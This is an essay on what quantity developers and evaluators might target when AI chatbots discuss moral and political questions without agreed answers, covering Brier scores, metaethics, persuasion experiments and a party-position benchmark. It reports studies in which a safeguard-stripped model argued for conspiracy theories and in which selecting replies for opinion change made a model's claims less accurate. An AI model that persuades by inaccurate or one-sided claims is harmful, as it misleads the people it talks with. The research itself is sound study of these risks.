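# Epistemic targets for AI on value-laden questions that have no agreed answer

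## Why a value question cannot be scored like a factual one

Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose AI chatbots every week, and some bring them political, moral and personal questions as well as factual ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these conversations can shift political views. Developers and evaluators have to decide how a good conversation would affect the person having it. One way is to choose an epistemic target, which is a quantity concerning what people know, believe or understand that developers train the system to raise or evaluators use to judge it. On a factual question, the obvious target is how far the person's beliefs moved toward the truth. The answer to a value-laden question depends partly on what matters or what is right. Beliefs have no agreed truth to move toward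 on such a question, so the target has to be something else.

Targets are usually proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what one cares about. A developer who wants people to understand housing policy cannot observe understanding, so she gives them a ten-question quiz after they talk to her chatbot. The quiz score is her proxy, and it also becomes her target once she trains the chatbot to raise it. A chatbot that drills people on those ten answers will produce high scores whether or not anyone understands housing policy any better.

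### Scoring against a known answer

A factual quiz can be scored against an answer sheet. The standard measures of belief all need this kind of ground truth, an answer that counts as correct independently of the person or system being scored. Accuracy is the share of someone's claims that match the ground truth. Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often their claims prove true. If a well-calibrated person makes a hundred claims with 80 per cent confidence, about eighty are true. Someone can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, a person who answers "50 per cent" to every item on a true-or-false quiz is perfectly calibrated if half the statements are true, but may know nothing.

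The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well a person tells true claims from false ones. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90, 70 and 40 per cent to three events, of which only the first two happen, scores

$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2+(0.7-1)^2+(0.4-0)^2}{3}=\frac{0.01+0.09+0.16}{3}\approx 0.087.$$

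Saying 50 per cent every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. If a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ but states $q$, her expected score is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which is smallest exactly when $q=p$, so exaggerating makes her expected score worse. This is a large part of the score's appeal as a training objective. But the score cannot be computed without outcomes.

The same holds for a conversation. Suppose a person believes a claim with probability $b$ before the chat and $a$ after it, and the truth is $y$ (1 or 0). Her improvement is $(b-y)^2-(a-y)^2$. If she drops from 55 to 43 per cent, she improves by about 0.118 if the claim is false, but the same drop makes her worse by about 0.122 if it is true.

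Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, deliberately shifted people's beliefs in both directions. In their first study, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief started at around 55 on a 0 to 100 scale. It fell by 12.1 points among people who heard the case against and rose by 13.6 among people who heard the case for, and the sizes of the two shifts did not differ significantly. The participants' own ratings were a misleading guide to which group had become better informed, because they scored the conspiracy-promoting chatbot's arguments higher (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and credited it with more new information. Finding out which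 group was better informed required checking the theories themselves. The researchers' automated fact-check, which used live web search, classed 91 per cent of them as false and 2 per cent as true.

Evaluators sometimes use expert consensus as the correct answer. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT had three rounds to talk people out of an economic misconception. The researchers gave the best score to anyone who switched to the consensus view among academic economists. Expert consensus is a reasonable substitute for truth when the question is about how the world works. Economists might well agree on how a rent cap affects the supply of flats, but their agreement would not settle whether a city should adopt one.

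### Three questions, each with a part one could check

Much of the argument over whether a city should cap rents is about consequences, such as whether sitting tenants end up paying less than they otherwise would, whether landlords sell or neglect repairs, and how many new flats builders start. An adviser can assign probabilities to these outcomes before a city adopts a cap, and the city can later study what happened and calculate a Brier score for the forecasts. Studies cannot settle how to weigh a tenant who gets to stay on her street against a newcomer who cannot find a flat, or whether an owner is entitled to whatever rent the market will bear, so two people who agree on every forecast could still vote differently.

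The question of whether eating meat is wrong also has a large factual side. Someone can check how farms keep and kill animals, how people fare on diets without meat, and how much land and greenhouse gas a kilo of beef takes. What a fish feels is a factual matter too, though the evidence is indirect. Even if all of that were settled, people could still disagree about whether an animal's suffering counts as much as a person's, and whether killing an animal painlessly wrongs it. Facts and values are also sometimes presented together. The philosopher McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes a video of factory farming with almost no narration. He argues that it gives viewers moral reasons without stating any, and that a viewer who changes her attitude because of it can be responding rationally. Someone could check whether the footage is typical of the industry,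 but could not look up how strong a reason it gives against eating meat.

The third example is a private decision about whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. The fees, staffing and inspection record are documented, a doctor can estimate the risk of another fall at home, and somebody can ask the parent what she wants. How much independence she should give up for safety is a value question, and so is what a son owes his mother when caring for her means losing his job. Some of the facts also stay unknown, because the family sees only the outcome of the choice it makes. If she moves and is miserable, nobody finds out how she would have been at home.

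### What "no ground truth" can mean

Researchers who test chatbots often group questions like these together. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built a set of "no-consensus" questions, which they define as questions with multiple valid answers on which human annotators are likely to disagree. The set includes "Are there parallel universes?", whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where they had a record of people's answers, they generally kept a question only if no answer had received more than 70 per cent of the responses. This is a sensible way to find disagreement, and their table lists a different source of it for each category (partial scientific knowledge, ideology, personal taste). But the shared label obscures whether a disagreement means that someone is mistaken. Parallel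 universes either exist or do not, so at most one of the two answers is valid, whereas two people can disagree about live music without either being mistaken.

A question can lack an agreed answer for at least three reasons. One is that nobody knows the answer yet. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied people who believed conspiracy theories about two recent events. The first was the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, where the conversations began three days later, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The second was the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when the public knew somewhat more. Participants talked with a chatbot instructed to reduce their belief, and ended about 7 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale than people who had chatted about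 something irrelevant. In the Trump conversations, the chatbot relied less on facts and logic than it had with older conspiracy theories, and more on advising caution while little was known. An evaluator could not then have scored the 7-point difference as movement toward the truth, but she could have assessed whether people were more confident than the evidence justified. Because the question has an answer, she could calculate a Brier score once that answer was known.

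In another situation, people disagree about the answer, but one side may still be right. Whether Adam and Eve lived does not depend on what a survey finds. Researchers easily overlook this. The crowd workers who sorted questions for *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) had separate categories for unsolved problems and for "controversial/debatable" questions, but the instructions described the controversial ones as subjective questions whose answers depend on the person. Many people on both sides of the argument about eating meat would reject that description because they think the other side is wrong.

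A value question may have no correct answer. This is easiest to accept for matters of taste, while philosophers still dispute whether it is true of moral questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) sorts unanswerable questions into kinds that include "no scientific consensus", "completely subjective" and "philosophical", and gives the usual advice for all of them, which is that a model should ideally express uncertainty. That is good advice for a question about the origin of the universe, but it stops making sense if a question has no answer. For example, a person who is 60 per cent confident that live music is more enjoyable, independent of anyone's taste, has no fact to estimate.

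A single question can involve an unknown fact, a disagreement about values, and the possibility that no fact settles that disagreement. With a rent cap, nobody knows yet what it would do to building in a particular city. People also disagree about whether present tenants should come before future ones, and it is possible that no fact settles that. An evaluator can wait for the building figures, and she can check whether a chatbot reported the disagreement correctly, since who believes what, and why, is a factual matter. To score how the chatbot handles the question of which tenants should come first, she needs a target that does not depend on an answer.

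### Attitude change as the target by default

The most readily available measure is attitude change, the difference between the views people report before and after a conversation. It needs no ground truth, and most experiments on chatbots and politics report it. In the best-known of them, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Rand, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 presidential election. They instructed the chatbot to be respectful and stick to facts. The conversations lasted roughly six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. *AI chatbots can effectively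 sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) puts this at about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots in experiments with the same design moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

These effects were measured under laboratory conditions. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), warns that the results may not carry over to real campaigns. But Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

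The 3.9-point shift doesn't show whether anyone was better off for it. One voter may have learned something true about Harris's policies that mattered to her. Another may have believed something false. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A third voter may have heard only carefully selected truths. As Rand told Waldron, "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." On the definition McKenna uses, persuasion succeeds when attitudes move in the direction the persuader intended. For the persuasion to be rational, the person must also change her mind because she recognises the reasons she was given. A before-and-after rating measures the change in her attitude but not whether those reasons caused it.

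Rewarding a model for changing opinions can also make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a given reply will change the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. On two of Meta's open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The loss of accuracy seems to have been a by-product of selecting replies only for predicted opinion change. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, its accuracy fell further but its persuasiveness did not rise.

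AI is also more persuasive than people, at least in text. In the 2026 experiments on UK policy questions, 48 per cent of those who began opposed to a stance supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with human persuaders, who included champion debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues set out to measure persuasive power, and the figure does that well. But it would be a poor way to grade a chatbot that is supposed to help people think about policy, because the experiments did not establish that the stances were right.

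Attitude change can become the target without any developer choosing it. If a team comparing two versions of a chatbot measures only the before-and-after shift in users' attitudes, it will keep the version with the bigger shift, or the smaller one if it is worried about manipulation. Aiming for the smallest shift is no more neutral, because new information should sometimes change a person's mind. For example, a daughter who believes that every care home is short of staff should change at least one of her views when she learns that the one down the road is not.

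Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth helps, but unevenly. When Costello and colleagues told the conspiracy-promoting chatbot to use only accurate arguments, its effect shrank by about two-thirds, to 4.55 points, while the debunking chatbot under the same rule still moved people by about 11. The rule probably favoured one side because that side was right, and so had more true things to say. On rent caps both sides have plenty of true things to say, and a rule against false ones would leave most of the persuasion untouched. Accuracy is still worth having there. It is the first of six candidates for a target that is better than attitude change:

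1. accuracy on the factual parts of the question, with the value part left ungraded;
2. calibration, together with consistency, meaning that answers to related questions fit each other;
3. understanding of opposing views, which an Ideological Turing Test measures by asking whether a person can state the other side's position so that its holders take the statement for one of their own;
4. fewer false beliefs about opponents, that is, a smaller gap between what a person thinks the other side believes and what the other side reports believing;
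5. better deliberation, judged by standards such as giving reasons, weighing counterarguments and respecting others;
6. choices that fit the values the chooser reports holding.

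## What accuracy can mean for a moral or political claim

The first candidate target grades only the factual parts of a question, which may miss real gains in accuracy. If eating meat is wrong, a chatbot that convinces someone of it has made her beliefs more accurate, just as it would by talking her out of a false conspiracy theory. Whether this argument works depends on what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Philosophers who study these questions, in the field called metaethics, give several incompatible answers. Four of these answers lead to different conclusions about whether a chatbot can move someone toward the truth on a value question.

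### Four accounts of a moral claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses the example of Jane, who thinks eating meat is morally wrong, and Eric, who thinks it isn't. Suppose Eric talks with a chatbot and comes away agreeing with Jane.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. Enoch's *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* discusses a strong version called Robust Realism, on which there are "perfectly objective" moral truths, though not every moral truth has to be of that kind. For a realist, Jane and Eric are like two people who disagree about the age of the Earth, and at most one of them is right. Eric has moved toward the truth if eating meat is wrong and away from it if it isn't. There is no agreed answer to score him against, and if a developer uses her own answer and is wrong, she trains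 the chatbot to make people's moral beliefs less accurate.

A safer option is to grade whether the conversation removed common causes of wrong moral conclusions. Realists usually count false factual beliefs, self-interest, prejudice and too little reflection among these. Someone could be free of all of them and still be wrong, so this target is a proxy for accuracy.

J. L. Mackie opened *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) with the thesis "There are no objective values." On the orthodox reading, he was an error theorist, someone who thinks that people who make moral claims are trying to describe objective values and always fail, so every substantive moral claim is false. Ridge's *Reinventing Ethics* describes this reading and then questions it, and *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* also disputes it, but the theory has had other defenders. Accuracy makes sense on this view, but it is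 a bizarre target. If these claims are all coded 0, a person gets the best Brier score by giving each one a probability of zero, including the claim that it is wrong to torture children for fun. Eric became less accurate when he joined Jane, though he wasn't necessarily accurate before, because "eating meat is morally permissible" also looks like a substantive moral claim. An error theorist who doesn't want chatbots to talk people out of morality has to choose a target other than moral truth.

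Relativists think that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a set of standards. In the crudest version, Jane's claim just reports that she disapproves of eating meat, and Eric's reports that he doesn't. Both reports can be true, but then Jane and Eric don't disagree, which is hard to believe. Kolbel, in *Faultless disagreement*, tries to preserve the disagreement. He defines a faultless disagreement as one in which A judges that *p*, B judges that not-*p*, and neither has made a mistake. Most of his examples are about taste, where he finds the idea most intuitive, but he lists moral value among the candidates. John MacFarlane, in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), developed a related view on which the truth of such a claim depends on the standards of whoever assesses it.

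The effect on a score is easy to see. Suppose Eric's confidence that eating meat is wrong rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and that the claim is true by Jane's standards and false by Eric's. By Jane's standards he has improved by

$$(0.2-1)^2-(0.7-1)^2=0.64-0.09=0.55,$$

and by his own he has got worse by $0.7^2-0.2^2=0.45$. The conversation and the change in belief are the same in both calculations. If the evaluator uses her own standards, she is grading how far Eric has come to agree with her. The target that relativism most naturally permits is a fit between Eric's verdict and Eric's standards, which he can get wrong, for instance by overlooking what his own principles imply about pigs.

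Some philosophers doubt that faultless disagreement is possible. If Jane's claim is true, then Eric believes something false and is mistaken, and if it isn't true, then Jane is mistaken. A relativist can reply that this argument uses "true" as if it meant the same for both people, when each step holds only within one set of standards. Even if that reply works, *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that learning of a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either party to revise a belief. If Eric's wife remembers a different balance in their bank account, he should check, but if she faultlessly disagrees with him about meat, her disagreement alone doesn't oblige him to reconsider. A chatbot that told him about her disagreement to make him think again would be relying on the wrong kind of reason.

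Expressivists deny that moral convictions are beliefs about how things are. To judge that eating meat is wrong is to have an attitude toward it, such as dislike or a desire that people stop. Jane and Eric disagree because their desires can't both be satisfied. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, held that moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) points out that on his view a moral speaker can't be mistaken. If Ayer is right, Eric's conversation changed what he wants, and there is no answer to whether it moved him toward the truth. Simon Blackburn's later version, quasi-realism, lets people go on calling moral claims true, but on this view calling Jane's claim true is roughly agreeing with her. An evaluator who gave Eric a higher score for accuracy would be expressing her own disapproval of eating meat.

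A designer would have to settle the dispute among realists, error theorists, relativists and expressivists before she could know what an accuracy score for Eric's moral view would measure. She can score his beliefs about farming without settling it, because all four groups can accept that he is right or wrong about how farms kill pigs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that realists and non-cognitivists (who include expressivists) can also agree that moral disagreements often result from disagreements about non-moral facts, such as an action's consequences.

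### Whether lasting disagreement shows that there is no answer

People have argued about such questions for thousands of years without agreeing, but that alone doesn't show that the questions have no answer. Mackie made the best-known argument from moral disagreement, which he called the argument from relativity. He started from the variation in moral codes between societies, between periods, and between groups within one society. He conceded that this variation doesn't by itself show that there are no moral facts, because scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they draw conclusions from inadequate evidence, while moral disagreement seemed to him to reflect different ways of life. He suggested, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. If ways of life explain the codes, no objective values are needed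 to explain them.

The argument depends on that second step, and realists have several replies to it. Some disagreements may be only apparent, as when two societies judge polygamy differently because they apply the same basic principle under different conditions. Others come from different factual beliefs, and people who disagree about the death penalty, for example, often disagree about its effect on the murder rate. Self-interest could explain why people resist a moral conclusion that would condemn their own habits, and why ethics has more disagreement than subjects in which nobody has much to lose. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a fairly short time, so it may be too early to give up on agreement.

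Philosophers therefore single out "radical" disagreement, the kind that would persist even in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope to reach. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argued that they had found a plausible case in research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who traced certain kinds of violence among white people in the American South to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many settlers in the South descended from herders, who protected their cattle by being known to retaliate. Northerners and Southerners don't seem to differ about any fact that would explain why Southerners excuse the violence more readily. But Doris and his colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion was tentative. Nobody knows whether the difference would survive if both groups examined their moral beliefs systematically, and philosophers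 disagree about what that would involve.

Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, report the view that if disagreements about a subject are faultless, and not merely persistent, there are no objective truths about it. But a long disagreement needn't be faultless, since one side may have been wrong the whole time. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that even a realist can accept faultless moral disagreement if "faultless" is meant in an epistemic sense. On one such reading, two people can both have reasoned well from what they knew, although one of them ended up with a false belief. The argument from persistence may also undermine itself, because philosophers have long disagreed about whether persistent disagreement rules out moral truth, and by the same reasoning that question would have no answer either.

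If a chatbot says of eating meat that "there is no right answer, it depends on your values," a moral realist would call that false, though it may sound modest. It is safer for the chatbot to report that people disagree and that no agreed method settles the question.

### Scoring the facts and leaving the values alone

To split the question, a designer lists the claims that bear on it and keeps those an observation could show to be true or false. She asks people for their probabilities on these claims before and after the conversation, then scores them once she has the outcomes. She can also ask which policy they favour, but she does not score that answer.

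Take an invented city that is considering a rent cap, and a tenant called Ana. Before she talks with a chatbot, Ana gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that sitting tenants will pay less over the next five years than they would have without the cap. She gives 0.8 to the claim that builders will start at least as many flats as they would have otherwise. Suppose the first claim is true and the second is false. After the conversation she still gives 0.9 to the first, but only 0.3 to the second. Her Brier score (lower is better) falls from

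$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2+(0.8-0)^2}{2}=0.325\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{(0.9-1)^2+(0.3-0)^2}{2}=0.05.$$

Ana is much better informed than she was, and she may still support the cap. Suppose she values it by taking the probability that tenants pay less and subtracting the probability that building falls, with each probability multiplied by the importance she gives that outcome. If she gives tenants a weight of 3 and building a weight of 1, the cap's value to her falls from $3(0.9)-0.2=2.5$ to $3(0.9)-0.7=2.0$, and she remains in favour. Her neighbour Ben starts and ends with the same probabilities, but he gives tenants a weight of 1 and building a weight of 2. The cap's value to him falls from $0.9-2(0.2)=0.5$ to $0.9-2(0.7)=-0.5$, so he turns against it. Under the factual target, the two conversations get the same grade. Under a target of attitude change, Ben's would count as a success and Ana's as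 close to a failure, or the reverse, depending on what the developer wanted.

### Better facts and unchanged opinions

In real experiments, people often behave more like Ana than like Ben. Many Americans overestimate the share of the population born abroad. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments, run over eleven years, that gave some people the correct figure. The figure lowered people's estimates of the size of the immigrant population but did little to change their attitudes toward immigration, even when the researchers explicitly corrected a wrong guess. *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal, 2020) describes an experiment that provided more information, giving half of the American participants five statistics. Those participants came to think better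 of immigrants already in the country. On the whole, their policy preferences did not change, although Republicans became more willing to increase legal immigration.

The results vary by issue. Martin Gilens found in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) that specific facts, such as how little of the US federal budget goes to foreign aid, changed people's policy judgements. One explanation is that someone may want to cut foreign aid because she thinks it is expensive, whereas few people oppose immigration because of a particular percentage. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that worry about immigrants leads people to guess a high number, rather than the reverse.

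This means that a chatbot could raise accuracy considerably on facts that don't matter to anyone's opinion, and the score would be correct but fairly useless. A designer could reduce the problem by asking people beforehand which of their factual beliefs would change their opinions if proved wrong, and scoring accuracy on those. The experiments also bear on the realist reply to Mackie, because if factual errors cause much moral and political disagreement, correcting them should reduce it. Correcting people's estimates of the size of the immigrant population doesn't seem to do so, but that is one fact, and the disagreement may never have depended on it.

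### Where facts and values do not come apart

Some words both describe and evaluate. Hilary Putnam's example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) is "cruel". A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising him, but a historian can use the same word to describe a king and explain why his subjects rebelled. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is cruel to keep a pregnant sow in a crate so narrow that she can't turn around. The designer can replace this with questions about the width of the crate, the sow's injuries and her stress hormones, and score people on those. Some philosophers think "cruel" can be fully separated into a description and a negative verdict. Others, including Putnam, reply that the description alone isn't enough to work out which new cases to call cruel, because that takes some grasp of why people object to cruelty. On either view, a person can answer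 all the replacement questions correctly and still not have an answer to the user's question. Arguments about rent also use words like this, such as "exploitative" and perhaps "affordable".

Deciding how much evidence is enough also involves values. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If wrongly accepting a claim costs $C_1$, wrongly withholding it costs $C_2$, and its probability is $p$, she minimises the expected cost by accepting it when

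$$p>\frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}.$$

Suppose a son and daughter both think their ageing mother has an 80 per cent chance of getting through the next year at home without a serious fall. The son considers a serious fall nine times as bad as an unnecessary move to a care home, so he will say that home is safe only if that chance is above 90 per cent. The daughter considers the two equally bad, so anything above 50 per cent is enough for her. They agree on the evidence but disagree on whether "Mum is safe at home" is an established fact.

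Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This is a good reason to ask users for probabilities, and it is how the son and daughter can discover that they agree about the risk. But the evaluator still has to make value judgements. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that scientists have to make decisions that involve values before they have any probability to report. In her example, pathologists counted different numbers of liver tumours in the same slides from rats exposed to dioxin. Somebody had to decide how to classify the borderline slides, and that choice made dioxin look more or less dangerous. The rent-cap score requires similar decisions. Before coding "builders will start at least as many flats" as 0, somebody has to decide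 which study to believe about what would have happened without the cap, and whether a 1 per cent drop counts. Who should make those decisions is part of the wider problem of the designer's own views, discussed later.

Users disagree about what makes a claim good enough to call true. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers who had described, in a few sentences, how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached a quarter. Most who asked for it mentioned only facts or accuracy, but those who said more wanted different things. Some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted processes such as peer review. Another group wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or objected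 to "political correctness". A chatbot that defers to expert consensus gives the people who asked for that what they want, but it may seem dishonest to those who want unpopular knowledge or object to political correctness. The answers were short and off the cuff, and two independent coders agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

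The same researchers read 50 of the participants' conversations and found that most weren't about facts. Of the 12 responses that contained factual claims, 9 had at least one error, and in two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. One user dismissed correct answers about the safety of Covid vaccines as propaganda. The sample is small, but it gives a reason not to measure truthfulness by users' satisfaction, even when those users ask for truthfulness.

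*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI system can reliably tell established fact from logical inference, subjective opinion and speculation. Marchal and colleagues also want the system to explain why a debate exists, for instance because data are missing or because people interpret the data differently, and to recognise a firm scientific consensus when a vocal fringe rejects it. A chatbot needs these skills to separate the factual parts of a question from the rest. But the paper also acknowledges that standards for evidence and authority vary between cultures, so the designers of such a test would have to justify labelling a claim "established fact".

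The designer still has to decide which facts to include. Suppose the designer of the rent-cap chatbot had listed only the claim about sitting tenants. Ana's Brier score would have been 0.01 both before and after the conversation, and the designer would have concluded that she had nothing left to learn. The formula can't show that the claim about building is missing. A chatbot trained on this shorter list could also leave people with a one-sided view of the policy without being penalized.

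During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues showed voters misleading claims about refugees by the candidate Marine Le Pen, the correct figures, or both. They reported in *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (2020) that the figures improved voters' knowledge but didn't reduce support for Le Pen. They attributed this to fact-checking also making immigration, her strongest issue, more prominent in voters' minds. A chatbot that corrected claims in the same way would fully meet a target based on factual accuracy, even if it had this effect.

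Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 18 per cent of people objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence opinions, making this the least popular trait in the study. A factual target lets a developer stop rewarding the chatbot for winning people over, which meets part of the objection. But the target can't guarantee neutrality, because someone still has to write the list of claims.

### What people would want if they knew more

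Political scientists have a method that seems to derive policy views from facts without anyone grading values. Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) uses it to estimate "enlightened preferences", the opinions a population would hold if everyone were as well informed as its best-informed members. The researcher starts with a survey that records people's policy opinions, their scores on a political knowledge quiz, and characteristics such as income, sex and education. She fits a statistical model that predicts each person's opinion from their score and characteristics, and lets the effect of knowledge differ between groups. Then she sets everyone's knowledge to the maximum, keeps their other characteristics the same, and averages the predictions.

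In an invented example, half of a city's residents rent and half own. Half of the renters are well informed. Of these, 60 per cent favour a rent cap, compared with 80 per cent of poorly informed renters, so 70 per cent of all renters favour it. Three-quarters of the owners are well informed. Of these, 30 per cent favour the cap, compared with 40 per cent of poorly informed owners, so 32.5 per cent of all owners favour it. Overall support is 51.25 per cent. If every renter answered like a well-informed renter and every owner like a well-informed owner, support would fall to 45 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

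Larry Bartels applied the same idea to six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). He estimated that incumbents did almost 5 percentage points better, and Democrats almost 2 points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. Althaus also found differences on policy questions, with estimated informed opinion more progressive than actual opinion on some social issues and more conservative on the reach of government.

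A developer could use such an estimate to score a chatbot, giving it credit when a user moves toward what well-informed people like her believe. The main objection is that the method compares different people and treats the gap between them as the effect of knowledge. Well-informed renters may also be more interested in politics than other renters, have friends with different opinions, or have absorbed their university's outlook along with the facts. Statistical controls remove only the differences that the survey measured. The quiz also usually covers general political knowledge, such as which party controls the legislature, and that knowledge is rarely why someone opposes a rent cap. The immigration experiments are a better test of what information does because they gave facts to randomly chosen people, and those facts changed policy views very little.

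An estimate of enlightened preferences predicts what share of a group would favour a policy if its members were well informed. Even a perfect estimate would be the wrong standard for grading an individual's view. Ana, who cares more about sitting tenants than most renters do, could know everything about rent caps and still disagree with most well-informed renters. A chatbot rewarded for moving her toward their view would be persuading her to adopt other people's priorities. Enlightened preferences are more useful as a warning about polls, since they suggest that a majority may depend on what respondents happen to know.

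### Separating the description from the grade

A question about a value dispute can have a factual answer. For example, a chatbot can correctly report where a party stands on a policy proposal whether or not the party is right. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested how models report such positions, using published party statements from the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The benchmark has 485 items from 15 parties, and each item asks where a party stands on a proposal. For each one, the researchers used a language model to rewrite the party's explanation as a passage of four to six sentences, then gave the passage to the model under test and asked for a brief answer.

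Peters and colleagues also changed the evidence in five ways. They removed the passage, made it vague, buried it among irrelevant passages, replaced it with the view of a distant opposing party, or added a second passage with the opposite position. Three smaller AI models then judged every answer, and the majority verdict counted. The judges only described the answers, using thirteen yes/no questions, some of which applied only to certain versions. The questions included whether an answer commits to a definite position, adds claims that weren't in the evidence, praises the party's stance or uses outside knowledge. Peters and colleagues then scored the answers by fixed rules that depended on the evidence. An answer that commits to a definite position passes if the passage was clear and fails if it was missing, vague or contradicted by a second passage.

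This arrangement puts the remaining value judgements in a table where a critic can find and change them. On the items with no passage, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time and got a perfect score. Responses from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash usually stated that the evidence was missing but often gave an answer anyway, based on what the models had learned in training. They scored 83 and 74 per cent. Yet when they gave such answers on the German items, Claude's matched the party's real position 93 per cent of the time and Qwen's 79 per cent. The scoring rules penalise those answers because Peters and colleagues think a model shouldn't go beyond the evidence it has. Someone who cared more about whether voters get a correct answer could reverse that rule and recalculate the scores without asking the judges anything new.

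On the German items, the overall scores were 91.8 per cent for Claude, 91.3 for GPT and 86.6 for Qwen. Scores averaged 97 per cent when the evidence was clear and were nearly as high when it was irrelevant or surprising. They fell to 86 per cent with no evidence, 85 with vague evidence and 80 with contradictory evidence. With vague passages, the models often stated a position that the text didn't support. With contradictory ones, GPT and Qwen frequently reported whichever position came first. The Dutch data showed the same ranking of the models but not this pattern. Scores for impartiality averaged 98 per cent. The weakest area, at 85 per cent, was what Peters and colleagues call epistemic calibration, meaning that an answer sounds as certain as the evidence allows. This is different from the match between stated probabilities and outcomes.

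The benchmark has weaknesses that matter for anyone who wants to copy it. Peters and colleagues didn't check the AI judges against human ones. Their rules also give every question equal weight, so a small unsupported detail counts against a model as much as an invented central argument. That weighting is also a value judgement. And the benchmark measures only what a model writes, so it can't show whether reading the answer gave a voter a more accurate picture of the party.

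One of the thirteen questions, whether the answer softens the intensity of the party's rhetoric, was also less descriptive than the rest. Of the impartiality questions, models did worst on this one, particularly for the far-right AfD, whose score improved most when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A". The judges also agreed least on it, with an agreement coefficient of 0.79 against 0.97 to 0.99 for the other impartiality questions. Whether a summary "softens" a speech depends partly on how strong a fair summary ought to sound. The rewriting also roughly doubled the density of intensifying words such as "massive" and "radical" in the German passages, so a model that toned a passage down could have been bringing it closer to what the party originally wrote.

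## Calibration and consistency when no answer can be checked

Calibration and the Brier score both require outcomes, but no later event will show whether Ana is right to be 80 per cent confident that a rent cap would be unfair to landlords. Researchers have tried three methods that don't need an outcome: comparing a model's confidence with the answers people give, rewarding people for reporting their opinions honestly, and testing whether beliefs change in a consistent way.

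### Matching the spread of human judgements

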